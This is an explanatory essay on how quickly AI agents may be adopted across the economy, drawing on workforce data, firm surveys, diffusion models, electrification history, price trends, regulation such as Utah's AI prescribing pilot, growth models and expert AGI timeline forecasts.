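Customer service is an obvious place to look for lost jobs, because AI can answer routine questions fairly well. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, which suggests that AI may have contributed, but companies also cut such jobs when demand is weak or when customers switch from calling to using an app. In the Philippines, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association.

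A fall of 5.3% in under three years is about 2% a year. At that pace, call centres would lose a little under a fifth of their jobs in ten years. This would be a serious loss for the workers, but much smaller than one would expect if agents took over most calls. However, jobs can fall more slowly than agents take over calls if companies keep their staff and answer more calls.

Across the economy, few firms report that AI has changed their employment. In the Census supplement, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But these are shares of firms, so one that cuts thousands of jobs counts the same as one that cuts a single job.

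### How well firms predict their own use

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, so researchers can compare their forecasts with what the firms later did.

In November 2025, 17.3% of firms used AI, and firms' survey answers implied that this share would rise by about four points, according to Goldschlag. By mid-May it had risen 3.3 points, to 20.6%. The firms' forecast was off by less than one point, while a forecast of no change would have been off by more than three. Their forecasts were less accurate over the following six months. Between December and early May, the share of firms expecting to use AI never exceeded 23%, but 24.6% were already using it by early October.

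Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, made the same comparison for 2023 to 2026. On average, firms' predictions were within two percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly by industry, according to the Bureau's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels report that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their expectations.

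An error of two percentage points is proportionally much smaller when a fifth of firms use AI than it was when only one in 25 did. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the number of users to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. The same article notes that firms in finance and professional services, where AI use is already high, were still underestimating its growth in late 2025.

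Accurate totals may also hide wrong predictions by individual firms. If 5% of firms plan to start using AI and don't, while another 5% start without having planned to, the predicted total will still match the actual total.

Six months is also a short time for a forecast. Many firms that expect to use AI by then have probably already chosen a product or started a trial. Over ten years, or twenty such periods, errors of two points in the same direction each time would add up to 40 points. Random errors of that size would typically add up to about nine. So far the errors have gone in both directions, but a bigger problem is that firms cannot know today what agents will be able to do in 2035.

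Firms have been much worse at predicting how AI will affect the size of their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years. Now 39% of respondents expect a reduction in the coming year. If they are overestimating by the same ratio as last time, about 17% will report a reduction.

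Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about AI's effects on their firms. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts can't be checked until about 2029.

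## Earlier technologies and models of how adoption spreads

Firms can predict their own use of AI fairly well six months ahead, but forecasting its use in 2036 requires some idea of how adoption proceeds over many years. Many earlier technologies followed an S-curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. Fitting such a curve to the survey data on AI can't reliably predict adoption in 2036, because data from the early years are consistent with almost any ceiling. The history of earlier technologies is more useful because it shows what slowed their spread, and forecasters can ask whether agents face the same obstacles.

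### Fitting an S-curve to early data

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

A(t) is the share of firms that use the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The number g is the growth rate at the start, when adoption is far below K. Adoption reaches half of K at the midpoint m, which is also when it rises fastest. The constant e is about 2.718.

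Suppose 4% of firms use agents when first measured and 18% do two and a half years later. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 30% fits both points if its growth rate, g, is 0.91 a year, and so does a curve with a ceiling of 90% if g is 0.67 a year.

| Years after the first reading | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1.25 | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 18% |
| 3.5 | 24% | 30% |
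| 4.5 | 27% | 44% |
| 7.5 | 30% | 79% |
| 12.5 | 30% | 90% |

The curves differ by one percentage point midway between the readings, a gap few surveys could detect, but by about 60 points ten years after the second reading. The curve with the lower ceiling also starts out faster, so rapid early growth is not evidence of a high ceiling.

Even with a third reading, a small error can greatly change the estimated ceiling on adoption. The Census Bureau's figures for the share of American firms using AI were about 4% in 2023, 18% in December 2025 and 24.6% some ten months later. The Bureau changed its question in between, so the three figures don't really belong on one curve. A curve fitted to them anyway would level off at about 40%. If the last reading were one percentage point lower, the ceiling would be 34%, and if it were one point higher, 50%. The Bureau's figure has moved by more than one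 point between two rounds of the survey.

The logistic curve also assumes a fixed ceiling. The ceiling for agents probably changes, because the number of firms that could use them profitably depends on what agents can do and what they cost. Even a perfect fit to the data up to 2026 might at best give the ceiling for the agents of 2026.

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that separates two reasons for adopting something new:

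dA/dt = (p + q × A/K) × (K − A)

The left side is how fast the share of users rises. K − A is the share that has not adopted yet but eventually will. The number p is the rate at which these people adopt on their own, for example after seeing an advertisement. The number q measures how strongly existing users influence them. A/K is the fraction of eventual users who have already adopted. If p is zero, the result is the logistic curve with g equal to q.

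In a hypothetical market of 100 eventual users, with p at 0.03 and q at 0.4, adoption starts at three people a year. It rises to about nine a year once 20 people have adopted, peaks at between 11 and 12 a year when nearly half have, and falls to about four a year when only ten people have yet to adopt.

A burst of publicity can therefore look like the steep part of an S-curve. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the sequel to the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (discussed below), makes this point about ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. Those users were mostly curious early adopters, and a year later the number had apparently reached only 200 million. A forecast that extended the growth of the first two months would have been far too high. The slowdown was not a ceiling, though, since AI systems have gained hundreds of millions of users since then.

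Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, model agent adoption as a combination of use driven by novelty, which fades, and use driven by usefulness, which grows, so total use can dip before it rises. They show that it is very hard to estimate these two rates separately from early data alone. Much of their testing uses synthetic data, so this is a mathematical result and not evidence of how agents are spreading.

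### Seed corn and electric motors

Even a better product that requires no other changes can take two decades to spread. *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, a newsletter article, describes the spread of hybrid corn, which raised yields by 15% on the same land with the same equipment. The first company to sell the seed opened in 1926, and by 1945 farmers had planted it on 90% of the American Corn Belt.

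Electric power required far more changes. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network. But in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made businesses more efficient.

The layout of steam-powered factories delayed the large gains from electricity. Each factory had a single large engine that turned shafts and belts, which drove all the machines at the same speed. Architects stacked the floors around the engine, and machines stood where the belts could reach them. When owners first switched to electricity, they mostly replaced the steam engine and kept everything else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor ("unit drive") and could place the machines in the order that suited the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the transition to between 1880 and 1930. Electric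 drive saved energy, but Devine considers it more important that factories could produce more with the same capital and labour.

The economic historian Paul David made this story famous in a 1990 paper that compared the electric dynamo with the computer. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his explanation for the delay, which is that factories built for steam or water power were still usable and replacing them early did not pay. Electric lighting and motors did not reach half of full adoption or begin to affect productivity growth until the 1920s.

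An insurer that gives every claims handler an agent but keeps the old sequence of forms and signatures is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. If David is right, the insurer should expect modest savings until it redesigns the process. Some economists doubted that electrification had much in common even with computerisation, and David later published further evidence against them. The delay need not be four decades for agents, though, because in David's account it depended on how long factory buildings last, and firms will not have to demolish any buildings to use agents. Their old software, contracts and job descriptions are the closer equivalent, and some of these are much easier to replace.

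### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics people would use to judge a technology's benefits. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who settle 100,000 claims a year. In 2027, ten of them spend the year redesigning the process around agents instead of handling claims. The firm settles 90,000 claims, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees have built something valuable. In 2029, the new process allows the same 100 people to settle 130,000 claims. Measured productivity jumps, partly because the statistics never counted the redesign as an investment.

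Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, developed this into a model in which official figures understate productivity growth while firms make such investments and overstate it when the investments pay off. On a chart, the path dips and then rises, like the letter J.

*The Productivity J-Curve* also estimates the size of this distortion for computers. After adjustment for uncounted investment in computer hardware and software, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. The paper's 2018 version puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Adjusted productivity therefore grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official measure over those 13 years, long after most firms had bought their first computers. The corresponding effect for AI was "small but growing"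 in 2018.

Flat productivity statistics in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that agents had changed little. They would also be weak evidence of a coming boom, because a firm that wastes a year on a failed redesign shows the same initial dip as one whose redesign succeeds. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on productivity so far, which is what one would expect either early in a J-curve or if AI wasn't very useful to these firms.

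### AI as a "normal technology"

Sarma and colleagues list three questions that divide AI forecasters: how limited current AI methods are, how fast capabilities will improve, and how fast AI will spread. The most influential argument that it will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

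*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method from its development into products, its adoption by individuals and its diffusion through society. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate this with software. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and software might eventually become extremely personalised.

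Each stage has its own speed limit, which for products often depends on how much harm mistakes do. DeepMind's program AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself to master a board game, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but safety limited how many cars could go on the road in each round, and the process took more than two decades. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are less dangerous, but they still do enough harm that companies can't let agents learn by making millions of them.

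Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten. Developers may have to repeat the cycle of trial and correction in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules often prevent them from pooling the data. Changes that require many parties to agree can take longer still. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

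Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so data on AI use could count against it but a new benchmark record would not. They point out that 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But PCs were expensive and chatbots can be free, and the comparison does not account for how many hours people spent using each. They think AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC when adoption is measured by hours of use.

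The guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day, which shows how slowly people change their habits. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 started to pick the right model automatically, without users having to learn anything. A better product can sometimes remove the need to change a habit, which would otherwise take years.

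The guide treats doctors as a more typical case. In an American Medical Association survey, most used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects more than capabilities do. They also want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient to AI's risks.

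Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential and the obstacles to it. People who see only the potential say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, while those who see only the obstacles reply that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but call this "only the *starting point* of analysis", because regulators and researchers might find ways to make trials faster.

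This makes the forecast less certain than it was in the 2025 essay. If institutions set the pace and can reform, the pace through 2036 depends partly on political decisions that nobody has made yet. The restatement also takes seriously the possibility that AI could automate its own improvement, and proposes to measure it. The guide had said that AI was nowhere near doing this. In the first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that leading agents had produced, which supports caution. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between agents' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

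### What agents can do that motors could not

Workers had to build, ship and install every electric motor, while a firm can start using an agent over the internet on computers it already owns. The guide accepts this difference but argues that it makes diffusion only slightly faster, since "deployment is not diffusion." Giving people access to a tool is one step of many, and they still need to change how they work.

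Agents may be able to help with the other steps too. An agent can write the software that connects an insurer's old database to a new one, draft the new procedure and answer employees' questions about it, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory. theahura (2026) goes further in *AI is not a normal technology* and sees no reason why AI could not do any particular human task, including managing other AIs. If a task depends on unwritten knowledge, a developer can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

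That would weaken the point about unwritten knowledge considerably, though someone would still have to persuade a hospital to allow the recording. theahura also claims that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can acquire every human ability. This leaves out obstacles unrelated to ability, such as a law requiring a doctor's signature, which an AI couldn't provide even if it were better than any doctor.

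So the replies apply to only some of the obstacles. More capable agents can shorten the work of replacing old software and writing new procedures, but they can't by themselves change who is liable for a mistake, what a union contract allows or how long a regulator takes to decide. As agents improve, these legal, contractual and regulatory obstacles should account for a growing share of the remaining delay. They differ greatly between industries, and a hospital faces many more of them than a marketing agency does.

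There is little direct evidence yet of agents deploying themselves. According to the guide, OpenAI was sending its engineers in 2025 to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that installation still took a lot of human effort. The rapid uptake among OpenAI's own legal and recruiting teams in 2026 also depended on training sessions.

Other critics accept more of the essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion is slow where safety matters, but objects that the essay uses these points to play down AI's impact. *Lab vs. Life* notes that the essay also relies on the judgment that, as of 2025, benchmarks had led people to overestimate both AI and its rate of progress. That judgment has become outdated faster than the rest of the essay, because agents now do far more than they did when it appeared, though they still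 do worse in offices than on benchmarks.

### Falling prices and the cost of checking

AI is also getting cheaper much faster than electricity did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

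*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the article, uses data since 2023 and finds that the price of achieving a given score with AI fell on average by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. They fell fastest soon after a model first reached a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI's price has fallen 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century up to 1973.

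Estimates of such price declines vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score, and another in which they fell 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. In the comments on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asks how much of the fall is a subsidy from investors, who let AI companies sell at a loss. This matters for extending the trend, since a subsidy can't keep growing forever, but losses alone could hardly explain a 725-fold fall.

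A commenter called Mira raises a more serious problem for forecasts of adoption, which is that a firm that delegates work also pays for failed attempts and for a person to check the result. Suppose an agent handles an insurance claim for $10 and an employee spends $40 worth of time checking it. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the agent costs 77 cents, but the total falls only from $50 to $40.77. Another 13-fold fall would save less than a dollar more. After that, the firm can save money mainly by checking less, which requires agents it can trust.

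If David is right that old buildings held factory owners back, electricity itself wasn't the expensive part of the change for them either. Cheap AI has an advantage here that cheap power lacked, because a firm can afford to run several agents on the same claim and have them check one another. How well this works depends on whether the agents make different mistakes.

### Utah's rules for AI prescribing

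In medicine, regulators can directly set the pace of adoption. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026) describes a trial that began in Utah on 5 October. An AI from Nolla Health may issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and gels. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review each one after it is issued for the next 400, and then review only a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

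These stages depend on the number of patients, so Nolla would not get through them any faster by switching to a much better AI. But at 20 patients a day, the AI would reach the 500th in 25 days. A requirement based on patient numbers can therefore cause far less delay than one based on years.

More dangerous drugs will take longer because ruling out rarer errors takes more prescriptions. If a physician finds no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the limit is 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne cream. If a mistake with a drug can kill, a regulator might want to rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 prescriptions without a serious error. Each new group of drugs could need its own count, and each state could need to give its own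 approval.

Rules can slow the spread of agents for years in one field while adoption moves quickly in another, so a forecast for the whole economy has to average over both. Utah's pilot also supports Kapoor and colleagues' point that institutions can change. The state designed a way to allow AI prescribing, which few people would have expected from the history of medical regulation.

### Chips, electricity and finance

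Firms can use only as many agents as the available computers can run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world could soon support at most nearly two billion agents, or about one for every four people (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But this upper bound assumes models that need little computing power, and the best models need much more for each agent.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity measure also includes memory and communication between chips, which have improved a great deal. But demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A shortage would probably limit the depth of adoption before its breadth, because agents use far more computing power than chatbots.

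The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). AI's share of the increase, about 375 terawatt-hours a year, equals 43 gigawatts of constant consumption. Delays in connecting new sites to the grid are among the main constraints.

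Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so those 43 gigawatts would cost about $1.6 trillion, or more if the data centres ran below full capacity. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than half its revenue, and that this spending has been growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would raise it from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion.

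Investors might pay this if agents earn enough, but they could lose patience before firms have finished reorganising. That would be a problem for AI companies, since the J-curve implies that the largest gains come well after the first spending. A slower build-out would mainly delay the uses that need the most computing power. Existing agents would remain, and falling prices would let the same chips do more work each year.

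### Two ways to calculate economic growth

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect is Daron Acemoglu's, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplied two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy. A study of computer vision had found that automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of the work it could technically do. Multiplying these figures gives 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Acemoglu based the saving per task on early trials in which AI assistants cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of a task, so the saving per task is about 14.4%. Multiplying this by the 4.6% of tasks gives an overall saving of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then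 reduced the figure to 0.53%, because the trials had used tasks that were easier than average for AI.

The formula is still sound for work that AI does more cheaply, but its inputs date from when AI mostly answered questions. The last column of the table uses invented values to show the effect of agents roughly doubling each input.

| Input | Acemoglu (2024) | Illustration for agents |
|---|---|---|
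| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving on each task | 14.4% | 30% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6% |

Doubling all three inputs makes the result about nine times as large. There is a strong case for raising the first, since agents can now use a computer and finish long tasks that a chatbot could only discuss. Falling prices support raising the second, though the cost of fitting AI into a firm has not fallen nearly as fast as the cost of running it. The case for raising the third is the weakest. An agent that works alone could save far more than an assistant, but it might save no more if a person has to check everything it does.

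Even 6% is only about 0.6% a year. To get much faster growth, a model has to treat AI as additional workers and not only as a way to cut costs. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu do this in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). A standard formula for the output of an economy is:

Y = A × C^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, A is the level of technology, C is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. The exponents are typical values. If investors double the capital but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32%, because there are not enough people to use the new machines. Each further round of investment brings a smaller gain. But if AI can do all the work that people do, investors can also double the labour by buying more chips. Output then doubles too, which pays for another doubling. More AI researchers would also raise A, speeding up growth further.

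Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that economic growth about ten times as fast as today's is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that we should not be highly confident of this. In ten years, the world economy would grow by a third at 3% a year and almost 14-fold at 30%.

The large number depends on AI replacing nearly all labour. Suppose people must still do a fifth of all tasks, because the law requires it or because agents can't do them, and more output from other tasks can't make up for these. If everyone moves to those tasks, five times as many people as before will work on them, so output can rise at most fivefold. If people must still do half of all tasks, output can at most double. Neither Acemoglu's calculation nor Erdil and Besiroglu's includes an adoption curve. Acemoglu enters the share of tasks AI takes over as a single number, and Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would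 follow if that share were close to 100%.

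## What surveyed experts, forecasters and scenario writers expect

Both of these growth calculations depend on how much human work AI will take over, which has to be estimated separately. Researchers have tried to estimate it by asking AI scientists, economists and people with good forecasting records. The respondents' central estimates of when AI will match or replace human workers range from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions they were asked. Most of the questions are about what AI will be able to do, not how widely people will use it.

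### The 69-year gap in a survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. For each milestone, respondents gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The "median" usually quoted is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

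Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Others estimated when this would be true of every occupation, called "full automation of labour". Researchers had asked both questions in 2022 and in the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had 352 respondents.

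| Year of survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates are far apart and in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

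Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before answering the occupation question, people had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instruction not to.

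The forecasts depended on the form in which respondents gave them. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The published date of 2047 is based on both forms, weighted equally.

Most respondents probably worked out a date only when asked, so the wording could shift their answers by decades. Neither 2047 nor 2116 is therefore very reliable. The change between surveys is better evidence because the wording stayed nearly the same. The 13-year shift in the first date followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A change in who was surveyed probably doesn't explain it, since respondents from the two conferences in the 2022 survey answered much like the rest. But the occupation date had moved 26 years later between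 2016 and 2022, while AI was improving quickly, so these changes are noisy too.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a newer project, LEAP, which surveys a panel of experts and members of the public every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

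The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the survey's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey's definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Failure to meet this standard in a single occupation would therefore be enough to delay AGI.

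The 2050 date is also conditional. Experts first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. Assuming this happens, they then gave it a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but the typical expert seems to put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 20%.

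The same experts expect AI to have a very large effect without it. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, a combined 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

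Experts also expected agents to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. The best model had already passed 26 hours by September 2026, according to the benchmark-based estimate that Naam used, so the panel's members would probably forecast faster progress now than they did in the spring.

An earlier question comes closer to the spread of agents. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the panel's question, gives the experts' forecasts from before November 2025. They expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. This measures depth only loosely, because a worker could ask a chatbot two questions in an assisted hour or have an agent do everything. The forecasts are also compatible with very different shares in 2036. Extending the growth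 forecast for 2027 to 2030 gives 38% if the share rises by the same number of points each year, and about 91% if it rises by the same percentage.

The panel's energy forecasts suggest that AI's growth will slow after 2030. According to Aigazine, a news site, the experts expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. The share would grow sevenfold in about five years, then less than double over the next ten. More efficient chips could let the number of agents grow much faster than AI's electricity use.

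The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" AI progress as the best match for reality in 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The experts' answer was 23%, but Aigazine also reports this figure as the chance they gave to the scenario itself. A respondent who gives rapid progress no chance, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose it anyway, should answer 25%. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the difference, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

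The panel's experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts saw a chance of about 81% or more that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less.

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, expect AGI much earlier. Their median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecasting platform needs criteria it can verify, which usually makes the target narrower and easier to reach.

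### Named forecasters in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress than the panel does and has changed its dates several times this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.

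One reason was that METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had assumed it doubled every 5.5 months, and now assumed every four. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

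In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how long the speed-up minus one takes to double. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that quantity is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, a fivefold speed-up.

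The biggest change in forecasts came on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

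The new date depends heavily on one number from one company. That number is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, also changed his forecast in November. Earlier in the year, superintelligence had seemed to him at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

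Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them even less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know which method trains a better model. Persistent trial and error that combines known ideas could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

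The comparison is persuasive for experiments that are small, cheap and easy to score. It is less so for AI ideas that can be judged only through an expensive training run, since a computer can check a proof without training anything. METR's staff also found that none of the AI tests models designed for them were useful, so models may still have trouble choosing what to study.

A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that nothing like the forecast was happening there. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models do lack basic learning abilities and could not automate all office work, but that the forecast depends on AI first automating AI research.

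Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagree about how likely it is that, within three years, better software alone will set off a feedback loop that squeezes something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that AI can keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

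That is still early compared with the surveys. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online games shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

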